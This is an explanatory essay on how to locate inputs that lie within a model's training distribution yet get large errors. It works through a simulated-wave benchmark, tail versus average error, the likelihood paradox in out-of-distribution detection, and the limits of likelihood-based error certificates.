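# Finding the hardest samples inside a model's own training distribution

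## What it means for a sample to be hard but still in distribution

A hard in-distribution sample is an input that is of the same kind as the training data but on which the trained model makes a large error. A model can have such samples even when its average error is very low. For example, a network that forecasts humidity or predicts airflow around a car may do well on almost every case and badly on a handful. Users can't directly identify those cases without the correct answers, so research on the problem looks for warning signs that they can compute without them.

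### A wave as the running example

A simulated wave makes the terms concrete. Raonić, Mishra and Lanthaler (2025), in *Towards a Certificate of Trust*, trained a neural network to predict the state of a two-dimensional wave at time 5 from its state at time 0. They built every initial state by adding up sine patterns, or modes:

$$u(x,y,0)=\pi\sum_{i,j=1}^{K} a_{ij}\,(i^2+j^2)^{-r}\,\sin(\pi i x)\,\sin(\pi j y)$$

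The whole numbers i and j set how finely a mode ripples in each direction. K is the largest value either can take, so K = 20 gives 400 modes and K = 28 gives 784. The coefficients a are random numbers between −1 and 1. The decay rate r controls how quickly the modes weaken as they get finer. At K = 28, the finest mode is about twice as strong with r = 0.75 as with r = 0.85.

A formula gives the exact state at any later time t. Each mode keeps its shape and is multiplied by cos(cπt√(i² + j²)), where c = 0.1 is the wave speed. By time 5, the coarsest mode has completed about a third of an oscillation, and the finest mode at K = 28 has completed almost ten.

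The three researchers generated 1,000 training waves, drawing K uniformly from the whole numbers 20 to 28 and r uniformly from the interval 0.75 to 0.85. This random procedure defines the training distribution, and the 1,000 waves are draws from it. A held-out sample is another draw from the same distribution that was not used in training, and generalisation means making small errors on such samples.

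An in-distribution sample is one that the training distribution could plausibly have produced, whether or not it ever did. An out-of-distribution sample comes from some other distribution, and the training distribution would produce it rarely or never. A wave with K = 31 is out of distribution because the training recipe stops at K = 28. Raonić and colleagues tested their network on waves from a wider recipe, with K from 16 to 32 and r from 0.675 to 0.925. About a fifth of those waves still fall inside the training ranges for both K and r.

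The word "plausibly" is needed because the training recipe could in principle also produce a wave that looks as if it had r = 0.9, if all the fine modes happened to get small enough coefficients. With hundreds of coefficients, the chance of this is negligible. In practice, nobody needs to calculate it, because whoever generates a wave chooses K and r and can tell from those settings whether the wave is in distribution. Natural data, such as a hospital's archive of brain scans, come with no recipe or stated ranges, so we can only guess from the scans we have whether a new one belongs.

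A sample can be in distribution and still be more extreme than anything in the training set. Wade and Teferra (2026), in *A numerical study into neural network surrogate model performance for uncertainty propagation*, trained networks to predict a temperature field from four random numbers that determine the heat source. Training and test samples came from the same generator. One test field peaked at 783 K, 17 K above the hottest field in the training set, and the network underpredicted the peak by about 10 K. The sample came from the thin upper end of the distribution, which a few hundred training samples had not reached. Some inputs outside the region spanned by the training inputs still gave small errors. The largest errors occurred when the network predicted a peak temperature higher than any it predicted for its training samples.

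Researchers do not all use "out-of-distribution" in the same way. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) gives the usual definition and a second one, which covers samples to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize". Under the second definition, a hard in-distribution sample is a contradiction in terms. Raonić and colleagues lean towards this definition in places. In one experiment, they trained a network on a mixture of three families of fluid flows, and its errors on one family stayed large. They excluded that family when setting the boundary between in and out of distribution, then counted it as a success that their method flagged those flows as out-of-distribution. "In distribution and hard" seems the better description, since the flows were part of the training mixture.

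### Probability density and log-likelihood

For a quantity that takes separate values, plausibility is a probability, so each value of K has probability 1/9. The decay rate r can take any value in its interval, so the probability of any single value is zero. The useful quantity is the density, the probability per unit of length. The recipe spreads r evenly over an interval of width 0.1, so its density is 10 inside the interval and 0 outside. A density can exceed 1 because it is not itself a probability. The probability that r falls between 0.80 and 0.81 is 10 × 0.01, or 10%.

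Densities of independent quantities multiply. A wave with K = 20 has 400 coefficients a, each with density 0.5, so their product is about 10⁻¹²⁰. Statisticians therefore take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum where r contributes about 2.3 and each coefficient contributes −0.69. The log-likelihood of a sample is the logarithm of its density under a given distribution, or under a model fitted to data from that distribution.

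A single log-likelihood means little, because it changes with the units. With r measured in hundredths, the density of 10 becomes 0.1 and its logarithm changes sign. Comparisons between samples under the same model are what carry information. Raonić and colleagues give estimates of 19.78 for a wave with K = 28 and 16.12 for one with K = 31. Both are positive, and the wave from outside the training range has the lower value. (These are joint log-likelihoods, which rate an initial state together with the network's prediction for it.)

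### Average error and tail error

Let x be an initial state, y the correct later state and Ψ(x) the network's prediction. The error on one sample is some measure ℓ of the gap between y and Ψ(x). The average error weights the error on every possible sample by its density p:

$$\mathcal{L}=\int \ell\big(y,\Psi(x)\big)\,p(x,y)\,dx\,dy$$

Researchers estimate a model's average error by taking the mean error over held-out samples. Tail error is the mean over only the fraction of samples with the highest error, such as the worst 1%.

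Two networks can have the same average error but very different errors on their hardest samples. Suppose network A makes an error of 0.015 on every one of 1,000 held-out waves, while network B makes an error of 0.01 on 990 of them and 0.51 on the other ten. Both average 0.015, but on the worst 1% of waves, B's error is 34 times as large as A's.

Medians are even worse in this respect. *Convolutional Neural Operators for robust and accurate learning of PDEs* (2023), an earlier benchmark that includes the wave equation, reports a median relative error of 0.63% in distribution and 1.17% out of distribution for its best network. Neither figure would change if the errors in the worse half of each test set grew without limit.

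Wade and Teferra found this pattern when they scored each temperature field by its largest error at any point. For a network trained on the physical equation, this error averaged under half a percent of the temperature range over 1,500 test fields, but it exceeded 6% in 12 of them. A second network, trained on solved examples, had practically the same average and 18 fields above 6%. But it had fewer fields above 2% (61 against 85), so which network has the worse tail depends on the error threshold used to define the tail.

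A model with a better average can still have a larger worst-case error. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) describes networks whose predicted probabilities diverge from the correct ones by at most 0.0003 bits on average, compared with 0.0135 bits for a cruder predictor. On a set of constructed cases, however, the networks' largest discrepancy was about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the cruder predictor's was 0.188. This is weaker evidence than the heat experiment, because the training distribution may not plausibly produce some of the constructed cases. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) points to medical imaging models that can have high overall accuracy yet consistently fail on a rare but aggressive cancer subtype.

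*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) formalizes the tail by measuring a model's performance on the worst subpopulation that makes up at least a share α of the whole population. Nobody has to name the vulnerable group in advance. The user still has to choose α and judge what matters, since every network has a hardest 1%, and for a good enough network that 1% is harmless.

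Hardness also depends on the network and the error measure. For their waves, Raonić and colleagues use the L1 error, which adds up absolute differences over the whole field, so a narrow but severe mistake may barely raise it. *Can Data-Driven Dynamics Reveal Hidden Physics?* (2025) compares two networks on the wave equation, and the one with the lower squared error reproduced the wave patterns no better than the other.

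### Three reasons why a sample is hard

*Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* (Maini, Garg and colleagues, 2022) divides difficult samples into rare, complex and mislabelled ones. The paper studies classifiers, but the division also applies to networks that predict waves or temperatures.

A rare sample can be hard because the training set contains few similar ones. Raonić and colleagues isolated this cause with a toy problem in which a small network learned a function of one variable from 100 or 200 positive inputs and only a tenth as many negative ones. Across four target functions, the error was 3 to 10 times smaller on positive inputs than on negative ones. Adding more negative inputs closed the gap.

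A complex sample has an intrinsically complicated answer, and it can be hard even where data are plentiful. In another toy problem from the same paper, the correct answer is a slow sine curve for negative inputs and a sine curve that oscillates fifty times as fast for positive ones. The network was trained on 5,000 evenly spread samples, about 2,500 in each half. It learned the slow half well, but on the fast half it failed to follow the oscillation and predicted values near the mean. Maini and colleagues admit that they don't give "complex" a precise mathematical definition. They describe complex samples as a group that needs either a more elaborate model or more training data than the rest.

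A mislabelled sample can look hard because its recorded answer is wrong. In a collection of film reviews, Maini and colleagues found the sentence "The bottom line is the piece works brilliantly" labelled "negative". A model that calls it positive is right but is scored as wrong. Random noise in a measured answer has a similar effect, since no model could have predicted it. Errors on rare or complex samples are evidence of how well the model generalises. A large error against a wrong label mostly reflects the labelling, although wrong labels in the training set can also damage what the model learns.

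These causes are hard to tell apart from the outside. Maini and colleagues gave false labels to 10% of the images in a standard dataset, then tried to find them. Measures based on how a network first learns each image ranked a false label as more suspicious than a correct one between 58% and 90% of the time. A measure based on how soon the network forgets an image, once training moves on to other data, reached 94%. *Differences Between Hard and Noisy-labeled Samples* (2023) warns that people who clean a dataset by discarding whatever scores as difficult also throw away correctly labelled hard samples, which hold valuable information about the distribution.

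The wave data avoid the labelling problem because every answer comes from the exact formula, but rarity and complexity are harder to separate there. No value of K or r within the training ranges is rarer than another, so the hardest waves should be near K = 28 and r = 0.75, where fine modes are most numerous and strongest. But 1,000 training waves are very few for a space of several hundred coefficients, so every wave is far from its nearest neighbour and, in that sense, rare.

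The right remedy depends on why a sample is hard. More samples of the right kind fixed the rare case in the toy problem, but 2,500 samples did not help a network too limited to fit the fast oscillation. Simply giving difficult training samples more weight can increase the largest test error. When Wade and Teferra tried it with 400 training fields from their more variable heat source, the largest training error fell from about 18 K to 13 K, but the largest test error rose from about 30 K to 57 K.

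### The problem, and why an engineer would want it solved

Raonić and colleagues mostly study out-of-distribution samples, but a short passage near the end of their paper discusses a model's performance within its own training distribution. They describe the main challenge as identifying the hardest samples that still belong to that distribution. Checking K and r doesn't help, because every candidate passes. The waves have to be ranked by the model's error, which nobody has measured. Raonić and colleagues propose estimating it from the joint log-likelihood, using a curve fitted on 64 training samples.

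Hard samples matter in practice when engineers use such networks in place of classical numerical solvers. In *Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs*, Huang and Stuart (2026) compared the two on flow through porous ground, fluid flow and vehicle aerodynamics. The networks could be much faster at low to moderate accuracy, but the classical solvers did better at high accuracy. They also note that a network's performance may vary substantially from input to input. For reliable use, they call for ways to detect inaccurate predictions, and for classical solvers that verify, correct or replace the doubtful ones.

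Suppose an engineer screens 10,000 designs with a network that fails badly on 100 of them. If she cannot tell which, she must either trust all 10,000 predictions or run the slow solver on every design. If a method flagged 500 designs, including nearly all of the bad 100, she could run the solver on only those 500 and avoid 95% of the runs, even though about four out of five flags would be false alarms. The failures may also occur on the designs where errors do the most harm. If she is looking for parts that stay cool, a network that underestimates peak temperatures, as the one in Wade and Teferra's experiment did, will make the most dangerous designs look safer than they are.

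## Why the hardest samples are difficult to find: the theory

An engineer could look for a network's failures by picking designs at random and running the slow solver on them. If the failures make up a fraction q of the training distribution, one random sample misses them with probability 1 − q, and n independent samples all miss them with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The chance of hitting at least one failure is therefore

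$$1-(1-q)^n$$

Raonić and colleagues fit their error curve on 64 samples. That many random samples have a 47% chance of including at least one from the worst 1% of the distribution, and a 6% chance of including one from the worst 0.1%. A 95% chance takes 299 samples for the worst 1% and 2,995 for the worst 0.1%.

A small sample also tends to understate how bad the failures are. Half the time, more than 1% of the distribution has a larger error than the worst of the 64 samples. In Wade and Teferra's heat experiment, 12 of 1,500 test fields had an error above 6%. Someone who tested only 64 fields would have about a 60% chance of seeing no error that large.

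A test that finds no failures still puts an upper limit on the failure rate, q. Setting (1 − q)ⁿ to 0.05 and solving for q gives roughly 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 64 checks without a failure, the engineer can be 95% confident that failures make up less than about 4.7% of the distribution, but that could still mean more than 450 bad designs among 10,000. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 checks without a failure. The rule assumes that the checks are independent and come from the same distribution as the designs she will screen.

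Every check requires the true answer, which for most fluid flows means another run of the slow solver. If one run takes an hour, 2,995 checks take about four months on a single machine. Importance sampling can reduce the number of checks by drawing more often from regions where failures seem likely and correcting for the resulting bias, but it requires some idea of where those regions are.

A number that can be computed without the true answer could show where the model is likely to be wrong. Raonić and colleagues call such a number a certificate, although it is not a proof. They use the joint log-likelihood, which the engineer could compute for all 10,000 designs. The remaining difficulty comes from the limits of what a likelihood can reveal about a sample.

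### Where a distribution ends

Many training distributions have no edge, although an edge seems a natural place to look for failures because the network saw few samples there. The wave recipe stops at K = 28, but a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, has positive density at every point on the line. The set of points with positive density is called the distribution's support.

Researchers disagree about whether supports help with real data. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, doubt that two collections of images have supports that don't overlap, because even the slightest Gaussian noise gives every possible image a positive density. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, find it extremely plausible that a collection of everyday objects and a collection of house numbers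 have no images in common. If so, a perfect density model of the objects would give the house numbers a density of practically zero.

A more practical boundary encloses all points whose density exceeds a threshold, chosen so that the region holds, say, 95% of the probability. For a standard bell curve, this region runs from −1.96 to 1.96. Le Lan and Dinh stress that it is only one of infinitely many sets that hold 95%. Another contains everything except the narrow strip within 0.063 of the mean.

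In high dimensions, unlike in one, it makes sense to leave out the middle of a Gaussian, because samples almost never fall there even though the density is highest. Take a Gaussian with 100 independent coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The squared distance of a sample from the centre is a sum of 100 squares that average 1 each, so samples lie near radius 10. The log-density at radius r is r²/2 below its value at the centre, so the density at the centre is about e⁵⁰ ≈ 5 × 10²¹ times the density at a typical sample. Yet the probability that a sample falls even within radius 5 is about 10⁻¹⁵.

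Volume explains this. Between radius 5 and radius 10, the density falls by a factor of about 2 × 10¹⁶, but the volume of a thin shell grows by a factor of 2⁹⁹, or about 6 × 10²⁹. Probability is density times volume, so the outer shell holds far more of it.

The typical set captures this. It contains the samples whose log-density is close to the average log-density of the distribution:

$$\left|-\log p(x)-H\right|\le\varepsilon$$

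Here H, the entropy, is the average of −log p(x), and ε sets the tolerance. For the 100-dimensional Gaussian, ε = 14 gives a shell between radius 8.5 and radius 11.3 that holds about 95% of the probability. The high-density region with the same probability is a solid ball of radius 11.2. Nearly every sample from the distribution is in both sets or in neither. The main difference is the interior, which the ball includes and the shell excludes. Density is highest at the centre, so a rule that flags only low densities will never flag it.

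At the outer end there is a different problem, because rare members and outsiders can have the same low density. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use Bayes' rule to write the probability that a sample x is an outsider:

$$P(\text{outsider}\mid x)=\frac{\alpha\,p_{\text{out}}(x)}{\alpha\,p_{\text{out}}(x)+(1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{in}}(x)}$$

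The probability that a sample is an outsider depends on α, the share of outsiders among incoming samples, and on the sample's density under both the member distribution, p_in, and the outsider distribution. Suppose members follow a standard normal distribution and outsiders are spread evenly between −10 and 10. A sample at 3 then has a density of 0.0044 as a member and 0.05 as an outsider. If 1% of incoming samples are outsiders, this sample has a 10% probability of being one. If half are outsiders, the probability is 92%. A density model fitted to the training data provides only p_in, not α or the outsider density.

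Raonić and colleagues place their boundary 1.5 standard deviations below the median likelihood of a few training samples. If the likelihoods followed a bell curve, about 7% of the training distribution would fall below that boundary. The hardest 1% could easily be in that 7%, and the method would then misclassify them as outside the distribution. This may not matter to a user who only wants to know whether to trust the prediction.

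Järve and colleagues prove that if the outsiders are spread evenly, ranking samples by their density under the training distribution is the best possible way to separate outsiders from samples that belong to it. This is a strong theoretical result in favour of likelihood, but the condition depends on how the data is described, because outsiders that are evenly spread in one description are bunched together in another.

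### The same samples in different coordinates

Suppose a factory makes cubes with a side x of up to one metre, and the density of x is 2x. A side of 0.8 m has a density of 1.6, and a side of 0.2 m has a density of 0.4. Now describe the same cubes by their volume z = x³. The rule for a change of variables divides the old density by the amount of local stretching:

$$p_Z(z)=\frac{p_X(x)}{|dz/dx|}=\frac{2x}{3x^2}=\frac{2}{3x}$$

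When the cubes are described by volume instead of side length, the large cube has a density of 0.83 and the small one 3.33. The small cube now has four times the density of the large one, the reverse of the original ratio. The probabilities haven't changed. Cubes with sides between 0.20 m and 0.21 m make up 0.41% of production under either description, but they have a high density by volume because they occupy a very short range of volumes. The ranking can reverse because converting lengths to volumes stretches some parts of the range more than others. Switching from metres to centimetres would stretch every length equally and keep the ranking the same.

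The density of a wave also depends on how we describe it. In terms of K, r and the coefficients a, every wave with K = 28 has the same density, so density can't help us find the hard ones. If we instead describe each wave by the strengths of its 784 modes and leave r to be inferred, a larger r confines the modes to narrower ranges, which raises the density within them. A wave with r = 0.85 then has a log-density about 470 higher than one with r = 0.75. The waves with strong fine modes, which should be the hardest, have the lowest density.

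Le Lan and Dinh start from the principle that, with unlimited data and a perfect model, an anomaly should remain an anomaly under any reversible change of coordinates. They show that density violates this principle by constructing, for practically any ranking of the samples, a change of coordinates under which density gives that ranking. Another change makes the density the same everywhere, so neither a density threshold nor a typicality test can distinguish one sample from another.

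A picture of 15,625 random pixels illustrates the point. Nearly all are close to black, and a few are white. The white pixels are about a thousand times rarer than the dark ones, but they occupy a thousandth of the volume of colour space, so their density is the same. A density threshold and a typicality test both accept the white pixels as normal, though they stand out to the eye, and flag only a certain dark grey that a viewer would hardly notice.

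Le Lan and Dinh concede that people rarely choose coordinates in order to mislead a detector, but they argue that cameras, image processing and resizing already impose coordinates that nobody chose with anomaly detection in mind. Their result shows that density can't guarantee anomaly detection, but only experiments can settle whether it works well in the coordinates that a particular field happens to use.

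One remedy they discuss is to divide the training density by a background density that describes possible outsiders. A change of coordinates stretches both densities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. This method requires guessing what the outsiders look like. Using a plain density threshold also involves such a guess, because it is equivalent to using the ratio with an evenly spread background.

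### The likelihood paradox

For many years, researchers assumed that generative models would assign low densities to unfamiliar inputs. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) traces the idea of refusing to predict on low-density inputs to a 1994 paper by Christopher Bishop. Nalisnick and colleagues tested the assumption on Glow, a normalizing flow. This type of network can compute an image's density because it turns images into Gaussian noise by a reversible change of variables.

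They trained Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then gave it photographs of house numbers from SVHN. They report likelihood in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the density, divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464 and the house numbers averaged 2.389. Each image has 3,072 values, so the gap of 1.075 bits per value corresponds to a density about 10⁹⁹⁴ times as high for the house numbers.

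The whole range of house-number likelihoods lay higher, so a few odd images did not cause the gap. Two other kinds of density model behaved the same way, and stopping the training early would not have prevented it. But when Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on house numbers instead, CIFAR-10 images did not get the higher likelihood. Later papers call the original effect the likelihood paradox, and Raonić and colleagues try their joint likelihood on the same two datasets.

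The same group proposed typicality as the explanation in a follow-up paper, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019). The house numbers would then resemble points near the centre of the 100-dimensional Gaussian, where the density is high but the model almost never draws samples. Consistent with this, a model trained on pictures of clothing gave its highest density to an all-black image, yet nobody saw it generate one.

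Their test compares the average log-likelihood of a batch of images with the average over the training set and flags the batch if the two differ too much in either direction. For Glow trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged 42% of pairs of house-number images and every batch of ten, with a false alarm rate of 1%. But when they trained Glow on faces and tested it on CIFAR-10, the likelihoods of the two datasets covered almost exactly the same range, and no test based on them could work. Batches also do little to help find hard in-distribution samples, because these are scattered among easy ones. If a batch of ten contains one hard sample, its average mostly reflects the other nine.

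Kamkari and colleagues offer a different explanation based on local intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which the data vary around a point. A sheet of paper in a room has intrinsic dimension 2, and a thread has 1. In their worked example, a model in three dimensions consists of a sheet that stands for the training data and a distant thread that stands for the outsiders. Both have a width of σ in the directions in which they extend and a tiny thickness ε in the others. The thread receives only a small share δ of the probability, and the ratio of the two peak densities is

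$$\frac{p(\text{thread})}{p(\text{sheet})}=\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\cdot\frac{\sigma}{\varepsilon}$$

With σ = 1, δ = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 10⁻⁸, the model would draw from the thread once in a million samples, but the density there is 100 times as high. Each further missing dimension multiplies the ratio by σ/ε. This also explains why the paradox occurs only when the outsiders are simpler than the training data. If they were more complex, a high density would have to extend over a large volume, and the model would generate them.

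To fix this, they accept a sample only if both its likelihood and its estimated dimension are high. They evaluate this test by AUROC, the probability that a random outsider looks more suspicious than a random member, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For a flow trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers, likelihood alone scored 0.063 and the combination scored 0.936. With faces as the outsiders, the score rose only from 0.391 to 0.655. The comparison somewhat favors the combination, because its score uses the best pair of thresholds for each false alarm rate, chosen in hindsight.

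Other corrections can make detection worse where there is no paradox. With a flow trained on house numbers, plain likelihood scored 0.987 at detecting CIFAR-10 images as out-of-distribution. Kamkari and colleagues found that a correction for image complexity lowered this score to 0.771, and a likelihood ratio to 0.302.

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have not settled on one cause of the likelihood paradox. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) describes three competing accounts: typical sets, errors in the model's density estimate, and the dominance of low-level features that different image datasets share. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) treats the paradox as unresolved and criticizes the usual corrections for reducing the model to one or a few numbers. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026)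 approaches it through entropy. The paradox may be less of a concern outside images. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) examines why it is rare in tabular data.

Much of the recent work changes how the data are represented. Järve and colleagues suspected that the problem came from representing images as pixels, so they fitted a diffusion model to the internal features of an image classifier. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, the likelihood of those features separated house numbers from CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 0.93. On datasets more similar to CIFAR-10, the average AUROC was 0.87, slightly below the best rival method's 0.91.

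On ImageNet-200, a larger dataset with 200 classes, the same approach scored 0.52 against similar images, which is close to chance. A simple Gaussian fitted to the same features reached 0.71. Järve and colleagues suggest that their diffusion model was too small or poorly trained for so many classes. If they are right, the approach did badly because the model estimated density poorly, even though density in that feature space carried some information.

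*Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bhuyan, 2026) fitted diffusion models to features from three image networks, again with CIFAR-10 as the training data. The AUROC on house numbers ranged from 0.737 to 0.977 depending on the features. The features that did worst on house numbers did best on blurred and otherwise corrupted photographs, with an AUROC of 0.981, compared with 0.57 for another network's features.

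Bhuyan also fitted each model twice, once to the raw features and once after rescaling every feature to the same spread. This rescaling stretches all samples equally, so it would not change the ranking if the densities were exact. In practice, one network's score for telling CIFAR-10 from the similar CIFAR-100 rose from 0.697 to 0.770. So both coordinates and estimation errors matter, and a user who sees a surprising likelihood can't readily tell which is responsible.

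The wave recipe shows that even an exact density can produce a version of the paradox. A wave with K = 28 and r = 0.9 is out of distribution, and the recipe with r = 0.85 would produce modes that weak with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰². But the coefficients are uniform, so the density does not fall towards the middle of their range. In terms of mode strengths, the wave with r = 0.9 therefore has exactly the same density as one with r = 0.85, which is the highest density any wave with K = 28 can have.

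A typicality test can't separate the two waves either, because their log-densities are equal. Counting dimensions doesn't help, because both have 784 modes. Comparing each wave's density with its density under a wider recipe would separate them by about 235 on the log scale, but only if someone thought to include r = 0.9 in that recipe. Raonić and colleagues found that the waves their method accepted as in distribution mostly had high decay rates. Mistaking such a wave for a familiar one may be harmless for an engineer, since a wave with weak fine modes is probably easy to predict.

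## Does low likelihood imply large error? The argument and its gaps

A density ranking changes with the coordinates, but it could still match a network's errors in the coordinates that a particular field uses. Raonić and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect this. They assume a network has a small average loss and derive an upper bound on its loss for a single sample, which is lower where the joint likelihood is higher.

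### From a small average to a limit on one sample

Let ε be the network's average loss on the training distribution, and let α be any number between 0 and 1. If a share q of the samples had a loss above ε^α, those samples alone would add more than q × ε^α to the average. The average is only ε, so q can be at most ε/ε^α:

$$P\big(\ell>\varepsilon^{\alpha}\big)\le\varepsilon^{1-\alpha}$$

This is Markov's inequality, though Raonić and colleagues credit it to Chebyshev. With ε = 0.001 and α = 0.5, both powers equal about 0.032, so a loss above 0.032 has a probability of at most 0.032. Changing α lowers one figure and raises the other. With α = 1/3, up to 1% of samples can have a loss above 0.1, which is a hundred times the average.

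The density p(x, y) enters in the second step. Let B be the set of samples with ℓ > ε^α, and let A be the set with ℓ × p > ε^α. Raonić and colleagues assume that p never exceeds 1. Multiplying a loss by p then can't increase it, so every sample in A is also in B, and A is at least as rare as B. Outside A, dividing by p gives

$$\ell\le\frac{\varepsilon^{\alpha}}{p(x,y)}$$

In the worked case, a sample with density 0.5 has a limit of 0.063, and one with density 0.01 has a limit of 3.2.

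An engineer can't compute p(x, y), because she doesn't know the correct answer y. The third step therefore replaces y with the prediction Ψ(x). This requires a further assumption, that the log-density changes by at most L times the change in y. Outside B, the prediction is close to y, so the replacement costs little. If ℓ is the absolute error, the result in logarithms is

$$\log\ell\le\alpha\log\varepsilon-\log p\big(x,\Psi(x)\big)+L\,\varepsilon^{\alpha}$$

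The middle term is the certificate with a minus sign, so a higher joint log-likelihood means a lower limit on the loss.

### Why the likelihood drops out

Suppose first that the density never exceeds 1. B is defined so that every sample outside it has a loss of at most ε^α, which in the worked case is 0.032 for common and rare samples alike. Dividing by a density below 1 only weakens this limit, raising it to 0.063 for common samples and 3.2 for rare ones.

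Densities often exceed 1. For example, samples spread evenly over a range of width 0.01 have a density of 100. If a network has a loss of 0.001 on every one of them, ℓ × p is 0.1 everywhere, so with α = 0.5 every sample is in A and none is in B. The derived limit would be about 0.0003, a third of the actual loss.

Replacing 1 with M, the highest density anywhere, repairs the second step and changes the limit to ε^α × M/p. But M/p is never below 1, so this limit is never tighter than ε^α, which holds without using the likelihood. Choosing units in which the density stays below 1 leads back to the first case.

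The published estimates fall in the second case. The wave with K = 28 has a joint log-likelihood of 19.78, or a density of about 4 × 10⁸. Without its last term, the formula would limit the wave's loss to less than 3 × 10⁻⁹ for any ε and α. Raonić and colleagues report an actual error of 0.097. The last term would have to be at least 17 to allow an error that large, but the derivation treats it as close to zero.

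The derivation also leaves out the samples that matter most here, the hardest in-distribution ones, because its third step holds only outside B, where the loss is already known to be small. It can't cover out-of-distribution samples either, because Markov's inequality applies here only to samples drawn from the training distribution.

Even a valid upper limit would not make low likelihood a sign of large error, since a limit of 3.2 is compatible with a loss of zero. Raonić and colleagues acknowledge that a low likelihood may go with a low error. They describe their formula as "a heuristic relation" that may not hold exactly, and they list the assumptions that may fail in practice: a network that generalises well, a good estimate of the likelihood, and a density that is smooth enough. They rest their case on the experiments, which seems right to me because the derivation gives no independent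 support.

### What a small average does guarantee

A small average loss does limit the average error over a region. If a region holds a share q of the training distribution, its average loss can't exceed ε/q, since otherwise it would push the overall average above ε. With ε = 0.001, the limit is 0.01 for a region holding 10% of the distribution, 0.1 for one holding 1%, and 1 for one holding 0.1%. For two small regions of equal volume, the share is proportional to the density, so the sparser region has the higher limit. This is close to what the derivation was meant to show, but the limit applies to regions and depends on their size.

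*Generalizing to any diverse distribution* (Loukas, Martinkus and colleagues, 2024) proves a related result for classifiers whose test inputs may come from any sufficiently varied distribution within a known domain. If the classifier reaches the same error rate whatever it trains on, training on the uniform distribution gives the best protection against the worst of these test distributions.

Suppose, for example, that one half of the domain is a hundred times as dense as the other, so that the sparse half holds about 1% of the training distribution. A classifier with an error rate of 0.1% could then be wrong on a tenth of the sparse half, which is 5% of the whole domain. If the training data were uniform, a classifier with the same error rate would be wrong on only 0.1% of the domain.

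Loukas and colleagues caution that their theorem does not account for inductive bias, a network's built-in tendency to learn some functions rather than others. The theorem covers every classifier with the given error rate, including ones that no training procedure would produce. It therefore shows that errors could concentrate in sparse regions, but whether to expect this depends on how networks learn.

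### The distance to the nearest training sample

One such reason is that the nearest training sample is farther away in a sparse region. Suppose a network fits its training samples exactly, and neither the correct answer nor the prediction changes by more than C per unit of distance. Then, at a distance s from a training sample, the prediction and the correct answer differ by at most 2Cs.

To estimate s, draw a ball of radius s around a new input x in d dimensions. Its volume is about s^d, ignoring a constant, so it contains about n × p(x) × s^d of the n training samples, where p(x) is the density of the input. The nearest sample lies roughly where this number reaches 1:

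$$s\approx\big(n\,p(x)\big)^{-1/d}$$

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) proves the version for evenly spread data, in which the loss falls at least as fast as n^(−1/d). Here d is the intrinsic dimension of the data, which can be far smaller than the number of pixels. Including p(x) extends the argument to uneven data, as long as the density hardly changes within the ball.

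The error can fall faster when the correct answer varies smoothly. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (2020) considers a smooth function approximated by straight pieces. The error shrinks with the square of the distance, so the squared error shrinks with the fourth power, or as n^(−4/d). Bahri and colleagues found roughly this rate in networks trained to imitate another network. The link between dimension and rate was less clear for image classifiers on standard datasets.

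The effect of density weakens quickly as the dimension grows. If the density falls by a factor of ten, the nearest sample is ten times as far away in one dimension. Wade and Teferra's heat experiment has four random inputs, and in four dimensions the nearest sample is 1.8 times as far away. A wave with K = 28 has 784 modes, and in 784 dimensions the nearest sample is only 0.3% farther away. Having 1,000 training waves instead of one brings the nearest wave less than 1% closer.

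Densities also vary far more in high dimensions, which has the opposite effect. The log-density gap between waves with r = 0.75 and r = 0.85 is about 470. Spread over 784 dimensions, that gap puts the nearest training wave about 1.8 times as far away at r = 0.75. This estimate is rough, because the nearest wave is too far away to treat the density as constant over that distance. It also mostly reflects the modes themselves being about 1.8 times as strong at r = 0.75.

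### Two parts of the joint likelihood

So far, the argument concerns only the density of the input. The certificate also includes the prediction, and its logarithm splits into two parts:

$$\log p\big(x,\Psi(x)\big)=\log p(x)+\log p\big(\Psi(x)\mid x\big)$$

The first part measures how common the input is, and the second measures how probable the prediction is given that input. Raonić and colleagues illustrate each part with one of the toy problems introduced earlier.

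In the problem with rare negative inputs, negative samples are a tenth as common as positive ones, so log p(x) is 2.3 lower at matching points on the negative side. The nearest-sample argument gives errors 10 times as large there if the function is no smoother than assumed above. The recorded answers also contained random noise, and averaging it over a tenth as many samples makes the resulting error √10, or about 3.2, times as large. The measured errors were 3 to 10 times as large, which is roughly the range between these two estimates. Adding negative samples hardly changed the errors on the positive side, so the error seems to have depended on the local supply of data.

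In the other problem, the inputs were spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the correct answer was

$$f(x)=\begin{cases}\sin(\pi x/2), & x<0\\ \sin(25\pi x), & x\ge 0\end{cases}$$

The input density is 0.5 everywhere, so log p(x) is −0.69 for every sample and can't reveal that the positive half is hard. (The input likelihood alone also failed on the fluid flows.)
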